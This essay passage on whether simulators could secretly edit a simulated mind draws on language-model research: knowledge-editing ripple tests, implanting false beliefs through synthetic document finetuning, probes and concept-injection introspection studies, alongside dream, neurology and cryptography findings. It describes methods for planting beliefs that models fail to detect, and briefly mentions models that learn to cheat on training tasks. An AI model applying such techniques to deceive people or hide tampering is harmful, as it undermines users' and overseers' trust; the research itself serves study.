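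### Prince's new brother

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a language model also changes the other facts that should change with it. They checked six kinds of related fact. One of their edits gave the musician Prince a brother called Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the edited model should say |
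|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas has a brother called Prince |
| Composition through the new fact | Nicholas's profession is the profession of one of Prince's siblings |
| Composition from another subject | the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a brother called Nicholas |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has a brother called Nicholas |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
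| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model could answer correctly beforehand. Even so, the methods that change weights averaged between 38 and 66 percent correct. Edited models nearly always answered correctly when a question used a different name for the same person, but they often missed logical consequences of the edit. When the researchers used ROME to edit a model called GPT-J, the model got 54 percent of these consequences right for randomly chosen facts and only 5.5 percent for facts about famous subjects. Belief holism would predict this difference, because famous subjects have more facts connected to them.

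When a model got a related fact wrong after an edit, its answer had usually changed. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the model LLaMA, only about a fifth gave the old answer. The rest gave a different wrong answer or an irrelevant one, or avoided the question with a phrase like "a mystery".

Models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that". GPT-3, the larger model, averaged between 78 and 90 percent this way. But a model, like a novelist, can reason correctly about an imaginary brother without believing he exists.

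Newer studies find similar problems. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that edits usually succeed for the fact itself but work much less well on questions that take several steps of reasoning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the ripple tests on two models that fill in missing words rather than writing from left to right. One model got a third of the logical consequences right and the other got half, though these scores come from only nine and eight edits, respectively. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for cases where a model asserts the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it. Dennett's patient does the same if she says she has a brother in Cleveland and then takes it back.

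### What the right result would be

Some of the difficulty is conceptual rather than technical. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what a correct edit would be. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Editing a model to believe that the moon is made of cheese raises more questions than anyone could list, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

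Edits also usually give no source for the new belief. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and believe it more or less firmly depending on the answer. What she should conclude also depends on her other beliefs, so there may be no single result that is correct for every mind.

These problems are less serious for a simulator than for an engineer. The engineer wants the model to believe what a rational person would believe after learning the new fact, but the simulator can choose any set of beliefs consistent enough that nobody questions it. He still has to choose one, and in the moon example that would mean inventing a great deal of history.

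Hase and colleagues also built a case where the right answer is known. They trained a small model from scratch on 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of simple sentences about an artificial world. In this world, where people studied affects what they probably do for a living. An ideal reasoner would calculate the probability that somebody is a politician by adding up, over all universities,

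P(politician | university) × P(she studied there).

One edit moved a woman called Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this inference. Across all the edits that should have changed a second fact, the model always learned the edited fact but got the second one right only 1 percent of the time. Its accuracy about other people hardly changed. The model was tiny by current standards and hadn't learned what "not" and "or" mean, so a larger one might have done better.

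### Forty thousand documents from a false world

The most successful method so far is synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on thousands of invented documents written as if a false claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a model with 70 billion weights.

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F, this would include reasons and consequences.
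2. Another language model wrote about 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text.

They compared this with AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same general kind as ROME, and with the most persuasive instructions they could find. They measured how deep a belief went in three ways.

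Generality is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. To test this, the cake model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The documents and the instructions worked well on these tasks, while AlphaEdit worked badly.

A belief is robust if it survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from instructions often collapsed, but most beliefs from documents survived, and some models tried to win the argument. Extra thinking didn't correct the beliefs either. In a related experiment, a reasoning model dropped the false belief partway through its thinking in at most 10 percent of cases.

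The third measure uses probes, which are simple statistical tests trained to tell true statements from false ones by the activations they produce inside the model. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then made the test harder by implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and training probes to find any consistent difference between truth and falsehood.

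| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the harder probe pick it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | no |
| Event before it ends | the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | in two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | generally yes |
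| Blatant error | gravity follows an inverse cube law | generally yes |

A model may still believe an implanted claim even if a probe can pick it out. Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have partly detected that the invented documents use more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does.

Plausibility mattered a great deal, as it does when psychologists suggest childhood events to people. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim explained about 60 percent of the variation in success on most measures. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. It is hard to say whether such a model believes the law, because it treats the law as true or false depending on what it is asked.

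This training seems mostly to bypass the model's judgment of evidence, which makes it more like tampering with the model than giving it evidence. When the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was false, the model's belief fell only for the blatant errors. A person who weighed the documents as evidence would have discounted all of them. The exception was a version that used invented conversations and told the model to pretend the claim was true. Once that instruction was removed, the model didn't believe the claim.

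In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a model separately on every claim. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact before each document, so that the model would later accept any new fact in the same position. On simple questions, the model used a new false fact without citing the prompt 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after 10,000. But it abandoned the belief under pressure more often than models trained specifically on that fact.

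An implanted belief may also fail to have the effect its designers intended. Researchers had hoped that implanting a belief would stop models that learn to cheat on their training tasks from misbehaving more widely, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that it did not.

### Noticing an inserted concept

In experiments first published in 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model could notice tampering as it happened. They inserted a concept into the model's activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). To find the pattern for "constellations", for example, they recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about constellations and subtracted its average activations for other words. They then told the model that they might insert a thought, added the pattern while it was answering, and asked whether it detected anything.

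The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never reported an inserted thought. For "constellations", it reported a sudden awareness of Orion and the Big Dipper. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the intrusion before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the intrusion from its own words. Inserting the same patterns while it answered unrelated questions didn't make it say "yes" more often, which suggests that the patterns weren't just making it more agreeable.

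The model usually failed to detect an inserted concept. After the researchers inserted the pattern for "ocean", it said it detected nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When a pattern was too strong, the model's answers became confused. When the researchers asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the insertion.

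Another experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that a simulated mind could catch its simulator. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when they also inserted the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. It apparently checked a record of its earlier intentions, which the researchers could also change.

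Later studies confirm that models register these insertions internally, but disagree about how significant this is. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model that almost always denied an insertion still carried a clear internal signal of it, which weakened in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the share of insertions it reported from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model was still poor at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted. Its answers conveyed about one bit of information, out of the roughly 3.2 bits that perfect identification would have conveyed.

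*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three models did better than chance at identifying where in a text an insertion had occurred, from ten possible places. Meaningless patterns of the same strength did not produce this result, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found evidence of real detection, but warns that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models failed to distinguish an inserted thought from a prompt that steered them towards a word. Training also affects detection. Lindsey found that models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, reported thoughts that weren't there at least as often as they correctly named real ones.

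These insertions are more like stimulating a brain with an electrode than implanting a belief, because they disturb the model while it is thinking. Training on false documents implants a belief by changing the weights beforehand, so nothing unusual has to happen when the model uses that belief. A model that is good at detecting inserted concepts might therefore miss an implanted belief.

### How implanted beliefs do on the five tests

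Implanted beliefs can affect a model's answers on other subjects. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had easily won approval. The model then mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a special marker before each invented document greatly reduced this effect. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a nonexistent river, though their own method mostly avoided this problem.

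The variety of the documents seems to make a belief fit with a model's other beliefs. Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when they asked about its consequences. A simulator might therefore do better to insert many small traces of a false world than one false sentence.

Whether an edited model reveals the false claim it learned depends on the question. Models trained with the best version of the method could almost never identify the claim when asked once. But asking whether they had any surprising beliefs often exposed it, apparently because the documents had described the claims as surprising. Someone writing the documents more carefully could avoid that mistake. It is harder to tell whether a model that keeps quiet actually believes the claim. Sutradhar and Roger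 also rewarded their model for using a false fact without mentioning the prompt, and admit that this makes its later silence weaker evidence of belief. A simulator who tried edits on copies of the astronomer and kept the copy that never mentioned missing stars might have selected one that still remembered them but didn't say so.

An implanted belief can last as long as the model's weights do, and many persist when someone argues against them. But a model's weights don't change while people use it, so this is weak evidence about whether the belief would survive months of new learning. The method for implanting beliefs is fairly reliable across models, and larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. The method is unreliable mainly for claims that conflict with basic knowledge.

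### From a language model to a simulated brain

A simulator may not need to know where a brain stores a belief in order to change it. Training an artificial network repeatedly compares its output with the desired output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference, and nobody has to understand what the adjustments mean. If a simulator could calculate similar adjustments for a simulated brain, he could change a belief even if it shared its connections with thousands of others, though he would have to check for side effects. The invented documents for one claim come to about 15 million words, which would take a person roughly a thousand hours to read, but the simulator could run the training on a stored copy of the brain while the simulation was paused.

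He would have to change much more than what the astronomer writes, because her beliefs also show in what she expects to see, how she feels and what she does before she puts anything into words. A model's beliefs show only in the text it writes. Most of the implanted claims were also impersonal ones about cakes or concrete. None of these experiments gave a model a memory of living through something, whereas the astronomer believes that stars were missing because she remembers looking.

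People may also be harder to fool because they question themselves more. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models rarely abandon an implanted belief while reasoning because nobody has trained them to examine their own beliefs, as scientists are trained to do. On the other hand, Hase and colleagues note that language models are much less coherent than people, so some failures to update related facts may be due to the model rather than the edit. A human brain might update more of those facts itself.

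If the results do carry over, plausibility should help the director. The claim that every star was in its place last night is plausible, unlike an inverse cube law of gravity, and little in the astronomer's mind contradicts it except one recent observation.

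## Whether an edited mind could detect the editing

A person who suspects that somebody has edited her memory can check it only against her other memories or her perceptions, and the editor may have changed those too. In *Regarding reality* (2011), the Cornell psychologist Shimon Edelman uses this difficulty to argue that no test could reliably show whether a person is awake, dreaming or inside a simulation.

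### Tests need a baseline

Edelman argues that any such test has to be statistical. An event can seem bizarre only in comparison with ordinary events, and since those vary, the person has to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Banks look for stolen credit cards this way, by comparing each purchase with the customer's past spending. The test therefore needs a baseline, a stored record of what normally happens.

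Suppose the astronomer has counted the stars in one patch of sky on every clear night for a year. The average is 400, and the counts typically vary by about 5. Tonight she counts 380. To see how unusual this is, she divides the difference from the average by the typical variation:

(380 − 400) / 5 = −4.

Chance would almost never produce a result so far from zero. But the simulators could raise tonight's count or lower the average she remembers. They could also make her remember that the counts varied by 20, which would make the result −1 and 380 an ordinary count. People rarely remember exactly how much something varied, so this might be the easiest change. Or the simulators could leave every number alone and make her think −4 is nothing special.

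Even with a sound test, she would not know what caused the anomaly. Edelman gives three possible explanations for an apparent miracle. Something may have leaked in from an outer world, physicists may not know enough about this world, or this world may not follow consistent laws. Simulators could make these explanations even harder to tell apart by tampering with what she knows about physics.

### Codes, keys and quirks

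Computer scientists protect stored data with cryptography, so Edelman considers whether a mind could protect its baseline in the same way. The astronomer could use a formula to turn her log into a short code, and memorise the code. If anybody altered an entry, the formula would give a different code. But simulators who altered the log could work out the new code and write it into her memory. They could also leave the old code in her memory and make her believe that the two codes matched.

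Edelman cites a mathematical result about a weaker attacker. In *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security*, Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2004) considered devices that hold a secret key, such as smart cards. The attacker can't read the key, but he can change it in any way a computer could feasibly calculate, and then see how the device behaves. This is generally enough to defeat the device. For example, he can set the first binary digit of the key to 0. If the card still gives the same answers, the digit was already 0, and if the answers change, it was 1. He repeats this for each digit until he has the whole key.

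Gennaro and colleagues proved that a device can resist this attacker only if it can destroy itself and has access to public data that he can't alter. The device can then use the public data to check that its secret is genuine, and wipe itself if the check fails. An inhabitant of a simulation has neither protection. The simulators can alter everything in her world, and if she arranged for her records to burn at the first sign of tampering, they could restore them from a saved copy. They can also read her secrets directly, so they wouldn't need the attack to learn them. She could still protect her records against random damage, because a device needs neither protection to survive an attacker who only flips digits at random.

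Another defence uses a device's physical quirks instead of a stored key. When a common kind of memory chip powers up, its cells settle into a pattern of ones and zeros that looks random but depends on the physical details of that chip. A circuit whose responses to inputs depend on such quirks is called a physically unclonable function, because nobody can build a second one that gives the same responses. Edelman thinks brains are idiosyncratic enough for some of a person's mental processes to check others in this way. He speculates that this may be why people still feel like themselves after sleep or anaesthesia.

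The method works only if the attacker can't get inside the device, but simulators can. Edelman argues that it would still make tampering harder, because changing even one memory would require altering the workings of the whole brain or the laws of physics in the simulated world. This seems optimistic, because a brain changes whenever it learns something. A check strict enough to detect one altered memory would also be triggered by ordinary learning, and loosening it to allow for learning might let a small edit through.

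The characters in Christopher Nolan's film *Inception* (2010) rely on a simpler test. Each carries a totem, a small object such as a loaded die. Only its owner knows exactly how it behaves, so nobody else can fake it in a dream. Edelman points out that totems wouldn't work. A rival who had to guess how the totem behaves couldn't fake it, but someone who could read the owner's memory could.

### Failing to notice in dreams

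Dreamers often miss that something is wrong even though nobody has tampered with them. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) write in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* that people in a typical dream accept what happens without evaluating it critically. Lucid dreamers, however, know that they are dreaming.

*Lucid dreaming incidence* (2016), which combines fifty years of studies, estimates that 55 percent of people have had at least one lucid dream and 23 percent have one a month or more. But in studies where students kept dream diaries without trying to have lucid dreams, only 0.3 to 1.4 percent of their dreams were lucid, according to *Differences in lucid dream reports and non-lucid dream reports* (Schredl, 2024).

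Schredl also analysed the diary of a man in Germany who recorded 12,769 dreams over 35 years. In 172 of them, he realised, or nearly realised, that he was dreaming. Most of these dreams came after he attended a workshop in 1996 and began asking himself, five to ten times a day, whether he was awake. They became rarer after he gave up the habit. He is only one person, but his diary suggests that people can learn to notice when they are dreaming.

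Schredl compared these dreams with 172 of the man's ordinary dreams. A judge found something bizarre in only 17 percent of the ordinary ones, so the man usually had little to notice. But in about thirty of them something bizarre did happen, and he still didn't realise he was dreaming.

In one of the near misses, the man was running through a department store when he jumped and floated up to the ceiling. He thought he was awake, and was constantly amazed that people could fly while awake. He must have remembered that people normally can't fly, or he would not have been amazed. So he had noticed the flying and knew it was abnormal, and his only mistake was the conclusion he drew.

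Dreamers notice little, even though some can do simple arithmetic while asleep. Konkoly and colleagues asked people questions during lucid dreams, in four laboratories in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands. Participants had practised answering with eye movements or by tensing facial muscles before they went to sleep, but they didn't know which questions they would be asked. When the researchers asked a sleeping 19-year-old for 8 minus 6, he answered correctly by moving his eyes left and right twice.

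The researchers asked 158 questions after participants had signalled that they were in a lucid dream. They received 29 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 28 that the raters could not agree on. The other 96 questions got no response. Only six of the 36 participants gave a correct answer, but those six could understand a question, hold it in mind and work out a reply while experiencing surroundings that weren't real.

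Ordinary dreamers may not be able to do as much. In *Bizarreness of Lucid and Non-lucid Dream*, Yu and Shen (2020) describe ordinary dreams as lacking metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and report that lucid dreaming and metacognition share some brain mechanisms. If this monitoring can stop while seeing and feeling continue, simulators might be able to suppress it without affecting much else.

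A dreamer who does notice doesn't necessarily wake up. One French participant heard the researchers' questions as if from the narrator of a film, answered the last of them, and went back to the party in his dream. A German participant correctly signalled 4 when lights flashed "4 minus 0" in Morse code, but after waking he remembered the question as "4 plus 0". Because both equal 4, he could not have discovered the mistake from his answer.

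### Patients who deny that they are blind or paralysed

Brain damage can take away both an ability and the means of noticing its loss. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about Harpaste, a woman in his household who suddenly went blind without knowing it. She kept asking her attendant to move her to another room because hers was too dark. Neurologists now call this Anton syndrome, after Gabriel Anton, who studied such patients in the 1890s. It usually follows damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain. Patients may confidently describe things that aren't there and blame the lighting when they walk into furniture.

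In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" for a similar condition in patients who didn't recognise that a stroke had paralysed their left side. When a doctor asks such a patient to lift her arm, she may say she has lifted it or that she is too tired. In the 1990s V. S. Ramachandran put ice-cold water into the left ear of a woman with this condition. The cold water stimulates the organs of balance and sometimes relieves the denial for a while. She then said her arm was paralysed and had been for days, but hours later she denied it again.

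Her brain had apparently recorded the paralysis, but she couldn't normally use that record, much as mice can keep a memory that only light will bring back.

Denial can also be selective. A patient who insists her paralyzed arm is fine can complain accurately about another symptom. This suggests that people don't have one general faculty for detecting faults in their own minds. If so, a simulator might disable someone's judgment about one subject and leave the rest alone. But the patients' denial doesn't convince other people, who can see that the arm isn't moving, and many patients come to accept the paralysis within days or weeks.

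### Answering only the questions that come up

In the opening chapter of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett asks how a brain could produce a detailed hallucination without constructing a whole false scene. He answers by describing a party game. One guest leaves the room, believing that somebody will tell the others about a dream. She must then reconstruct the dream by asking yes-or-no questions, but nobody has told the others anything. They answer "yes" if the last letter of her question is in the first half of the alphabet and "no" otherwise, unless this would contradict an earlier answer. The guest unknowingly makes up a strange story through her own questions.

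Dennett suggests that dreams and hallucinations may arise in a similar way. Perception normally involves guessing and testing the guesses against sensory input. If the tests start to give arbitrary results, the person's own expectations and worries will supply the content. The brain then has to provide only the details that she or her perceptual system actually checks. Dennett also notes that people who hallucinate often remark on how passive they were, and tend to stand and marvel instead of investigating.

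Simulators could therefore deceive an incurious person with little effort. A physicist is harder to deceive because she asks detailed questions, repeats them and writes down the answers. In the party game, a new answer has to agree with perhaps twenty earlier ones, but a new measurement of the electron's charge has to agree with more than a century of published results. Making people less curious might take simulators less effort than adding detail to the world.

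### Shortcuts and their traces

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers describes a shortcut simulation, which computes only what people are going to observe. If a bowl of ice melts with nobody watching, the simulators may need only a simple model that gives the temperature of the water a day later. They need a more detailed model if somebody watches the ice melt, and a far more detailed one if somebody films it for later scientific analysis.

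Most events leave traces on the things around them, however. A simplified hurricane would affect its surroundings slightly differently from a fully modelled one. Someone who studied the fallen trees and shifted sand years later could in principle work out that something was wrong with the storm. Chalmers therefore considers such shortcuts risky, though less so if simulators can control what people observe and when.

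Bostrom makes an exception to his shortcuts for computers, for a related reason. Computers use microscopic processes that nobody watches to produce results that people can check, so he thinks simulators might have to model every computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements.

Chalmers also reports a suggestion by the computer scientist Julian Togelius that quantum mechanics might be a sign of shortcuts in a simulation. On some interpretations, physical reality becomes definite only when somebody is conscious of it, as we would expect if simulators filled in details only when needed. But Chalmers replies that simulating all the indefinite possibilities may be no easier than simulating a definite outcome.

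Some flaws might be beyond the director's control. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* points out that if simulated people run simulations of their own, errors or shortages of computing power in an outer world can cause glitches in the worlds inside it. A director who was himself simulated might see a glitch in the simulation he runs and not know how to prevent the next one.

### A physicist, a notebook and a colleague

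Suppose a physicist measures the intervals between radioactive decays, which should be random, and finds that an hour of intervals exactly repeats an hour from the week before. A computer program that generates "random" numbers from a formula will eventually repeat itself like this. She prints a graph of the two sequences, writes about them in her notebook and tells a colleague. The director, who tracks what everyone believes, decides to edit.

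| Where the discovery has left traces | What the director has to do |
|---|---|
| her memory of the two sequences | remove it and fill the afternoon with something ordinary |
| her conclusions and her plan to check them | remove both, or she will look again tomorrow |
| her excitement | calm her down or give her another reason for it |
| her memory of the conversation | change what she and her colleague talked about |
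| her colleague's memory | make it match hers, and find anyone he has told |
| the notebook and the graph | replace the writing, including the dents on the next page |
| the data files and their backups | change one sequence in every copy, and any result that depends on it |
| the program that generates the decays | correct it, or somebody else will find the repetition |

Each change to a mind also has to pass the tests that edits to memories and beliefs have often failed. The notebook and the files are easier to change because, unlike a mind, they don't hold other beliefs that an edit could contradict. But if there are fifty traces and the director has a 99 percent chance of dealing with each one successfully, he has only about a 60 percent chance of getting them all.

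Delay makes the editing job much bigger. If one person knows about the repetition, and everyone who knows tells two new people a day, 2,187 people will know after a week. But a single missed trace may not expose the editing. If the physicist finds a stray copy of the graph next month, she will probably assume she plotted the same file twice.

Edelman thinks hiding an intervention might be impossible in practice. Some computing problems get exponentially harder as they grow, so even an enormous computer can't solve large cases. He suggests that preventing a brain from noticing an edit may be one of these problems, with the number of neurons as its size. Finding every other belief that has to change when one is edited may also take too much computation. He concludes that people should treat a statistically significant anomaly as evidence that somebody is manipulating their world. Simulators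 who wanted to stay hidden but lacked the resources to edit secretly could only start the simulation and leave it alone.

Edelman suggests that hiding an edit is exponentially hard but doesn't show it, so this isn't a strong reason to doubt the director. Experience with language models suggests that hiding an edit may be easier than that, because training can implant a belief in a model without searching through every combination of weights. The director also needs only an edit that nobody will question, even if it is imperfect. Edelman points out that simulators using a digital computer could stop the simulation while they calculated the next state.

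Instead of changing what the physicist remembers, the director could more easily arrange for her to find a fault in her data recorder. He would be giving her false evidence rather than tampering with her mind. A real case of a puzzling result followed by an equipment fault began in 2011, when a team of physicists announced that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light, arriving about 60 nanoseconds early. A few months later they found a loose fibre-optic cable. The physicist in the simulation would explain the mistake to her colleague and correct her own notebook, so most of the traces in the table would no longer matter. The director would still have to fix the program before anyone repeated the experiment with a new recorder.

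### Running it again

The director could avoid editing the mind or replacing the notebook page by rerunning the simulation from a state before the discovery.

But if the simulation always develops the same way from the same state, he has to change something or she will make the same discovery again. He can correct the program that generates the decays, or alter some random detail and hope that she doesn't compare the two sequences this time.

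The cost of relying on luck depends on how far back he goes. Suppose that the simulators want a century in which nobody notices an anomaly, and that each year passes without anyone noticing with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other years. If they start again from the beginning after each failure, an attempt reaches the end with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 37,600. On average, they have to run

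(1 / 0.9^100 − 1) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 376,000 years

to get their century. If they save the state after every successful year and go back only to the last saved point, the average is 100 / 0.9, or about 111 years. When each year passes with a probability of 0.99, the two figures are about 173 and 101, so saving matters much more when people often notice.

Even starting from the beginning might be feasible. Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of one second of its processing power. Doing 3,760 times that work, as in this example, would still take less than four thousandths of a second.

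A recent saved point is less useful if the evidence is older than it. If the physicist finds the repetition in thirty-year-old records, going back a year leaves them unchanged. The director has to return to a point before someone made the records, or go back a few seconds and alter them before she looks. The second option takes much less work, but he must also deal with anyone else who has used the records.

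Reruns that depend on luck could leave another kind of evidence. In the surviving history, a cloud may have covered the sky or a fuse may have blown whenever somebody was about to discover an anomaly. The inhabitants' memories are unedited, so they have a reliable baseline and might notice that experiments on certain questions fail unusually often. But the simulators would count this as noticing an anomaly too, and would rerun that year.

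If the simulated people have experiences, they still live through the years that the simulators discard. In the example, if every failed year runs to its end, the simulators discard about 11 years of everyone's life when they use saved points and about 376,000 years when they don't. Even if the director goes back only to lunchtime, the physicist has already spent an afternoon delighted with her discovery, though the physicist who continues from the saved point won't remember it.

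## Whether a perfect simulation makes its inhabitants' beliefs false

On the traditional view of simulated worlds, the director deceives the physicist about nearly everything just by running the simulation, even though removing a single discovery from her mind would take him a great deal of work. She believes she is sitting at a table with a notebook on it, but on this view there is only a computer. Chalmers disagrees, arguing that if she has spent her whole life in a simulation that models her world completely, she really is sitting at a table, and the table is made of bits. He says the same of a biological brain in a vat, so his argument does not depend on whether programs can have experiences.

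### Tables made of bits

Chalmers argues that the simulation hypothesis mostly combines two ideas. The first is that electrons and quarks consist of bits that change according to a rule, as the computer scientist Edward Fredkin has proposed. If physicists discovered this, nobody would conclude that there are no electrons or tables. The second is that somebody outside our space and time created the world. Many religious people already believe this, and they believe in tables too. For a brain in a vat, the hypothesis adds a third idea, from Descartes, that the mind lies outside the physical world and interacts with it.

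In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), Chalmers also relies on the premise that physical theories are structural, meaning that they describe how things affect one another and what we observe, but not what the things are in themselves. A photon, for example, is whatever does what physicists say photons do.

1. A physical theory is true of a world if something in that world has the structure that the theory describes.
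2. In a perfect simulation, some element of the computation corresponds to each particle, and these elements affect one another as the theory says particles do.
3. So the theory is true of the simulated world, which contains photons, atoms and tables.

The computation must also cause the inhabitants' experiences in the right way. If nobody is connected to it, Chalmers calls it simply a simulation.

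From outside the Matrix, we would say Neo is bald. But Neo learned the word "hair" from patterns of bits, so he is right when he thinks he has hair. Chalmers adds that the child in the film who tells Neo there is no spoon is wrong.

The argument assumes that the machine has this structure regardless of how anyone interprets it. Someone who agrees with Searle that computation depends on an observer's interpretation would say the computer contains only voltages that people could interpret as a table.

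### Whether anything in a computer is a metre long

The philosopher Terry Horgan denies that physics describes only structure. According to Chalmers, Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, such as being a metre apart, and that we believe the things around us have them. But nothing in the computer needs to be arranged that way, since it could store the two ends of a simulated table in chips on different continents. Horgan concludes that a brain in a vat is mostly wrong about its world, as most people assume at first.

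Chalmers answers with a comparison to colour. Apples look as if a simple, intrinsic redness covers them, as it might have done in the Garden of Eden. Scientists found no such quality, but people still correctly call apples red, because apples have whatever property makes them look red. Horgan accepts roughly this account of colour but not of space, while Chalmers thinks the two are alike. Space looks like one fixed container for everything. In relativity, lengths depend on the observer's motion, but people still correctly say that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall.

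Horgan could say that relativity only replaces one geometry with another, while a computer may contain nothing like a geometry. But some physicists take seriously the idea that space emerges from something that isn't spatial. If they are right, it would be odd to conclude that nobody has ever been tall. This makes Chalmers' view more plausible, though it doesn't prove that physics is purely structural.

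Christopher Peacocke imagines a flat world of sounds, in which each sound affects only sounds of similar pitch and can move up or down in pitch. Pitch does much of what a third dimension would do, but it doesn't seem to be a dimension of space. Chalmers thinks that if we discovered that one dimension of our own world had been pitch all along, we would say that space was partly made of pitch. This seems right if pitch also caused our experiences of that dimension, but he admits the case is less clear if it didn't.

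Peacocke also argues that someone who sees a real cube has evidence that she isn't in a simulation. Chalmers compares her to a zoo visitor who knows that nine out of ten apparent zebras are holograms. Even if the zebra in front of the visitor is real, she should be 90 percent confident that it is a hologram.

### Friends, punches and the Earth's core

Chalmers doesn't claim that structure alone makes every belief true. Neo's word "hair" can refer to something made of bits, but Chalmers thinks words like "friend" mean the same inside a simulation as outside. The physicist is wrong to believe that her colleague enjoys her company if he is one of Bostrom's shadow people, however convincingly he acts.

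Grace Helton argues that simulations with only one conscious person might be common, because they could need fewer resources to run and would cause less suffering. Chalmers agrees that living in one would be very bad, but says relatively few people would do so. If one simulation contains a billion conscious people and a million other simulations contain one each, only about one conscious person in a thousand is alone.

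In *The Virtual isn't Real*, Champagne (2024) doubts that simulated things cause anything. When one video-game fighter punches another, the computer produces both the punch and the other fighter's fall. He compares this to two houses that get their electricity from the same city, neither of which powers the other. That may be true of many games, but in a perfect simulation the computer would calculate what happens to the jaw from the position and speed of the fist. Changing either would change what happens to the jaw, which looks like causation.

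An imperfect simulation makes more beliefs false. If Bostrom's simulators leave out the inside of the Earth, a geologist is wrong to believe that it has an iron core. If they simulate only New York, its people are wrong about most of what is outside it. Chalmers compares such cases to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who unknowingly lives on a television set. Truman is right about the tables near him but wrong about most things further away, so Chalmers thinks he is more deceived than Neo. Chalmers expects most simulated people to live in large simulations, because each would contain billions of them. But he thinks that if we are in a simulation, there is at least a one in ten chance that it is a small one.

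### An illusion nobody could detect

In *Descartes' Evil Genius* (1949), the philosopher O. K. Bouwsma describes a demon who tries to deceive a young man called Tom. The demon first turns everything into paper, including the flowers and Tom's girlfriend, Milly. Tom soon notices because he can tell flowers from paper. The demon then destroys everything and gives Tom exactly the experiences he would have had if nothing had changed. Tom can see, touch and smell flowers, and no test shows anything wrong.

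The demon says these flowers are an illusion. Bouwsma replies that Tom uses "illusion" for things like flowers in a mirror, which he could detect by reaching for them. The demon can tell the new flowers from real ones only through a sense that Tom lacks. So the demon means something different by "illusion", and what Tom meant when he called them flowers isn't wrong.

Bouwsma has to assume that Tom couldn't be wrong in a way he could never discover, although he doesn't need Chalmers' computed flowers. Milly is a good reason to doubt that assumption. If the new Milly feels nothing, Tom is wrong about something he cares about deeply, even though he will never find out. Champagne makes a similar point about the past. If a man's partner forgets his infidelity after a blow to the head, he still cheated. Likewise, if a director erased every trace of the physicist's discovery, her belief about her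 afternoon would be false.

The two arguments also differ if the simulators ever show the inhabitants the machine. The inhabitants could then detect what the simulators had done, so Bouwsma's reason for saying they weren't deceived would no longer apply. On Chalmers' view, however, their tables would be as real as before.
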